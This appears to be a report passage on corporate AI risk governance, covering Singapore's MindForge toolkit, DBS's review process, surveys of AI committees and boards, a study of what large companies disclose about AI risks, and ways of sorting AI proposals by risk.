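Singapore's financial regulator and 24 firms developed an AI risk handbook under a project called MindForge. *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (Yeo, 2026) describes three documents: 26 pages for executives, 173 pages of detailed guidance, and 23 pages of case studies from the bank DBS, the private bank Julius Baer, the insurer Prudential and an unnamed investment firm. Linklaters explains that the executive volume has 17 recommendations to help firms follow the regulator's guidelines. They include building AI risks into the firm's existing risk framework and appetite, and preparing monitoring and contingency plans for each AI use before launch.

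DBS evaluates each AI use for legal and security requirements, ethics and governance, and tracks all its models in a central repository, Yeo reports. DBS's *Responsible and Ethical AI in Banking and Finance* (2025) presents the process as three questions:

- **Can we use it?** Staff check the data's security, privacy, access and quality.
- **Should we use it?** The use of data must be purposeful, unsurprising, respectful and explainable.
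- **How do we use it?** Staff rate the use's importance, register it and assign responsibilities, including to senior managers.

The second question catches problems that separate legal and security reviews could miss. A bank might be able to guess from card payments that a customer is pregnant, and might find a lawful way to use the guess, but most customers would find that surprising.

For generative AI, DBS added a taskforce from several departments, moved approval to more senior managers, and began with internal uses under close human oversight. Its customer-service assistant, for example, transcribes and summarises customers' queries and suggests answers to 1,000 officers, who deal with the customers themselves. The officers use it for more than 250,000 queries a month, or about 12 each per working day. This is much safer than the invented assistant that pays refunds by itself. But an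 officer with a customer waiting may accept a wrong suggestion, and DBS doesn't report how often that happens. Like the other firms in the handbook, DBS is describing its own system, so the case shows how a large bank can organise the work, but not how well the arrangement performs.

### The three lines when everyone builds and uses AI

Business units used to depend on an IT department or a supplier for most of their software. Now a customer-service manager can write instructions for an AI assistant in an afternoon. The manager is still in the first line but is now also a developer, and so should test the assistant and control changes to it. Risk staff can't examine every such tool, so they have to set the rules, check how units rate their own tools, and test only the riskiest.

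Spink and Davis advise that the people who build a system should never be the only ones to approve it. The manager will need help with testing, and the people who know how to do it are often in the risk team. If a risk specialist designs the test and then approves the result, nobody independent has checked either. The Bank of England's forum feared this loss of independence in 2022. A large bank can avoid it by having one specialist advise and another review.

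The separation between the lines also becomes less clear when risk staff use AI themselves. Suppose the bank's risk team has a language model read every customer chat and flag bad answers. The team now owns an AI system that makes its own errors, so it should register the tool, name an owner and have somebody outside the team test it, especially if it runs on the same model as the assistant.

Internal auditors face a similar temptation when they can have AI read all 250,000 chats instead of reading 60 themselves. They may want to tell the board that they "examined every chat", but that claim is misleading if the tool finds only 40% of the wrong answers. The auditors should grade a random sample by hand and report the tool's detection rate with their findings. They shouldn't ask the risk team to validate the tool, because they have to judge that team's work. The IIA's standards require an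 outside assessment of internal audit at least every five years, which is far too infrequent for software that a supplier may change several times a year.

### Surveys of committees and boards

Estimates of how many companies have an AI committee range from about a quarter to over half. Spink and Davis collect three, from the research firm Gartner, the IAPP and an Australian survey, the Responsible AI Index. Gartner sells advice, so it gains, as the IAPP does, when companies think they are behind their peers. A fourth estimate comes from IBM (2026), whose October survey covered large employers in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

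| Survey | Respondents | Companies with a dedicated body |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2024 | 1,808 worldwide | 55% had an AI board |
| IAPP, 2025 | 670 worldwide | 39% had an AI governance committee |
| Responsible AI Index, 2025 | 418 in Australia | 33% had an AI risk or governance committee |
| IBM, 2026 | 3,221 executives | 26% had an AI committee of the board itself |

The figure for all companies must be lower, because small firms rarely have committees for anything.

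The most recent figures on boards come from IBM's survey of senior executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 98% said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that the survey's results are self-reported, not audited. In McKinsey's survey from mid-2024, only 17% said the board oversaw AI governance (*AI Oversight*, 2026). The two years between the surveys and their different samples explain some of the gap. The surveys also asked different questions, and a board can assign responsibility without exercising oversight, by adding a line to a committee's terms of reference.

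When IBM asked who is accountable for harm caused by AI agents, respondents most often chose the chief information or technology officer, but only 17% did so. Only 37% had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance. More than half said their framework did not fully cover suppliers' and partners' AI, and 21% monitored that risk continuously.

Four in five respondents said that an AI incident had reached the board or top executives in the past year. Of those, 40% reported a change to AI policy as a result, so about 48% of all respondents had an incident that reached the top but reported no resulting policy change. It would be surprising if companies had nothing to learn from so many incidents, though some incidents don't call for a new policy. A company where bad news reaches the top may also be better run than one where it doesn't.

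Executives may also be too confident. In the Responsible AI Index, 77% of organisations believed they could design and build responsible AI, but only 25% had clearly assigned responsibility for it. Carney and Davis report a 2025 survey of 419 corporate leaders that asked about 12 practices, such as training staff, monitoring AI performance and listing AI on the risk register. Each practice was used by between 19% and 28% of organisations.

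### What the largest companies disclose

Researchers can check survey answers against companies' public documents, which they can read for themselves. In an October 2026 study, Saeri and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group, selected the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. They collected 539 annual reports, policies and other documents, mostly in early 2026, and looked for any mention of 24 AI risks. An AI model classified the passages, and people checked every result.

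Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none (95% confidence interval: 54% to 70%). The top 100 mentioned an average of 2.9 risks each, and the banks and insurers among them mentioned no more than that on average, despite their stricter rules.

Of the top 100 companies, 41% mentioned discrimination and 35% mentioned weapons and cyberattacks, the two most common risks. Only 6% mentioned over-reliance on AI or its unsafe use, the category closest to automation bias. Four companies mentioned the loss of human agency, which includes handing key decisions to AI, and one mentioned the risks of several AI agents interacting.

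Saeri and colleagues report that Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design but did not influence the analysis. Some of the research group's other funders are among the companies studied. The result is not the flattering one a bank might prefer.

The study measured whether companies acknowledge AI risks, not whether they control them. If the bank writes in its annual report that "AI systems may give customers inaccurate information", it has acknowledged a risk, but it may not have measured the assistant's error rate or be able to switch the assistant off outside working hours. A lawyer may have added the sentence only to protect the bank from shareholder lawsuits. A company that publishes nothing may still test its AI every week. Saeri and colleagues invited companies to correct the record, but only 16 replied, so the silence of the others is hard to interpret.

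Saeri and colleagues also looked for safeguards. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported at least one, but companies rarely connected a safeguard to a particular risk. A company could truthfully report that it has an AI committee or trains its staff without ever having tested its AI assistant. Saeri and colleagues therefore want companies to report which safeguard addresses which risk. To show that disclosure rules can change behaviour, they cite research which found that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% compared with European peers after reporting became compulsory. AI risk has no unit comparable to tonnes of emissions, so a similar rule for AI would also need to require test results.

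### Do companies with committees have fewer incidents?

The evidence doesn't show that AI governance committees reduce AI risk. The closest finding comes from the IAPP's 2025 survey. According to Spink and Davis, organisations with such a committee reported fewer issues when developing AI. But the respondents often run these committees, and they were reporting problems during development rather than harm to customers. Companies with committees may also have more money and better engineers, which could explain the difference.

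Incident counts could make a safer company look worse. Suppose one company has 40 AI incidents in a year but records only 10 because it has no central place to report them. Another company, with a committee and a reporting rule, has 25 incidents and records 20, twice as many as the first.

A company with many divisions could run a fairer test by introducing the new arrangement in half of them, chosen at random, and in the rest six months later. During those six months, it would plant the same errors in both groups and compare how many each group caught and how long each took to stop the faulty system.

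### Delay, shadow AI and sorting by risk

Managers complain that committees slow everything down. In a survey of 1,667 executives responsible for AI, which IBM and Oxford Economics ran between April and June 2026, 75% reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action (EconoTimes, *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*, 2026). This doesn't show that the delays were wasteful, since a committee has to delay some actions to be useful.

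A review committee's queue can easily become absurdly long. If a company's staff propose 120 AI uses a year and its committee can properly review four at each monthly meeting, 72 will be left at the end of the first year. Anyone who submits a proposal then will wait 18 months. Most will use a personal chatbot account instead of waiting, so the delay will turn a use the committee could have supervised into shadow AI.

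The usual answer is to sort proposals by risk, as Carney and Davis recommend. Suppose 84 of the 120 proposals are low-risk, such as drafting internal emails with an approved tool. A manager can approve these the same day under standing rules. A specialist in the business unit reviews the 24 medium-risk proposals within a week. The committee reviews only the 12 riskiest, including the customer-service assistant, and can spend a whole meeting on each.

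Sorting fails if people who want a quick approval can choose the rating. If units wrongly rate 5% of the 84 uses as low-risk, about four risky uses start without a proper review, and a spot check of a quarter of the 84 would find about one of them. Spink and Davis want the triggers for central review to be explicit and verifiable. The answer to "does it use sensitive data?" is harder to fudge than the answer to "is it high-risk?". The rating also has to change when the use changes. For example, an assistant that only drafts replies for staff needs a new rating once it can pay refunds.

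DBS offers some evidence that a company can review AI projects carefully and still deliver them quickly. Its award entry, in Celent's *DBS's Responsible AI and Data Use Framework* (2025), lists among the framework's benefits a fall in the average time generative AI projects take to produce value, from 18 months to two or three. On its own web page, DBS describes a similar fall for AI projects, from 15 months to under three, but attributes it to reusable components, templates and automation. Both accounts come from the bank, and neither separates review time from building time.
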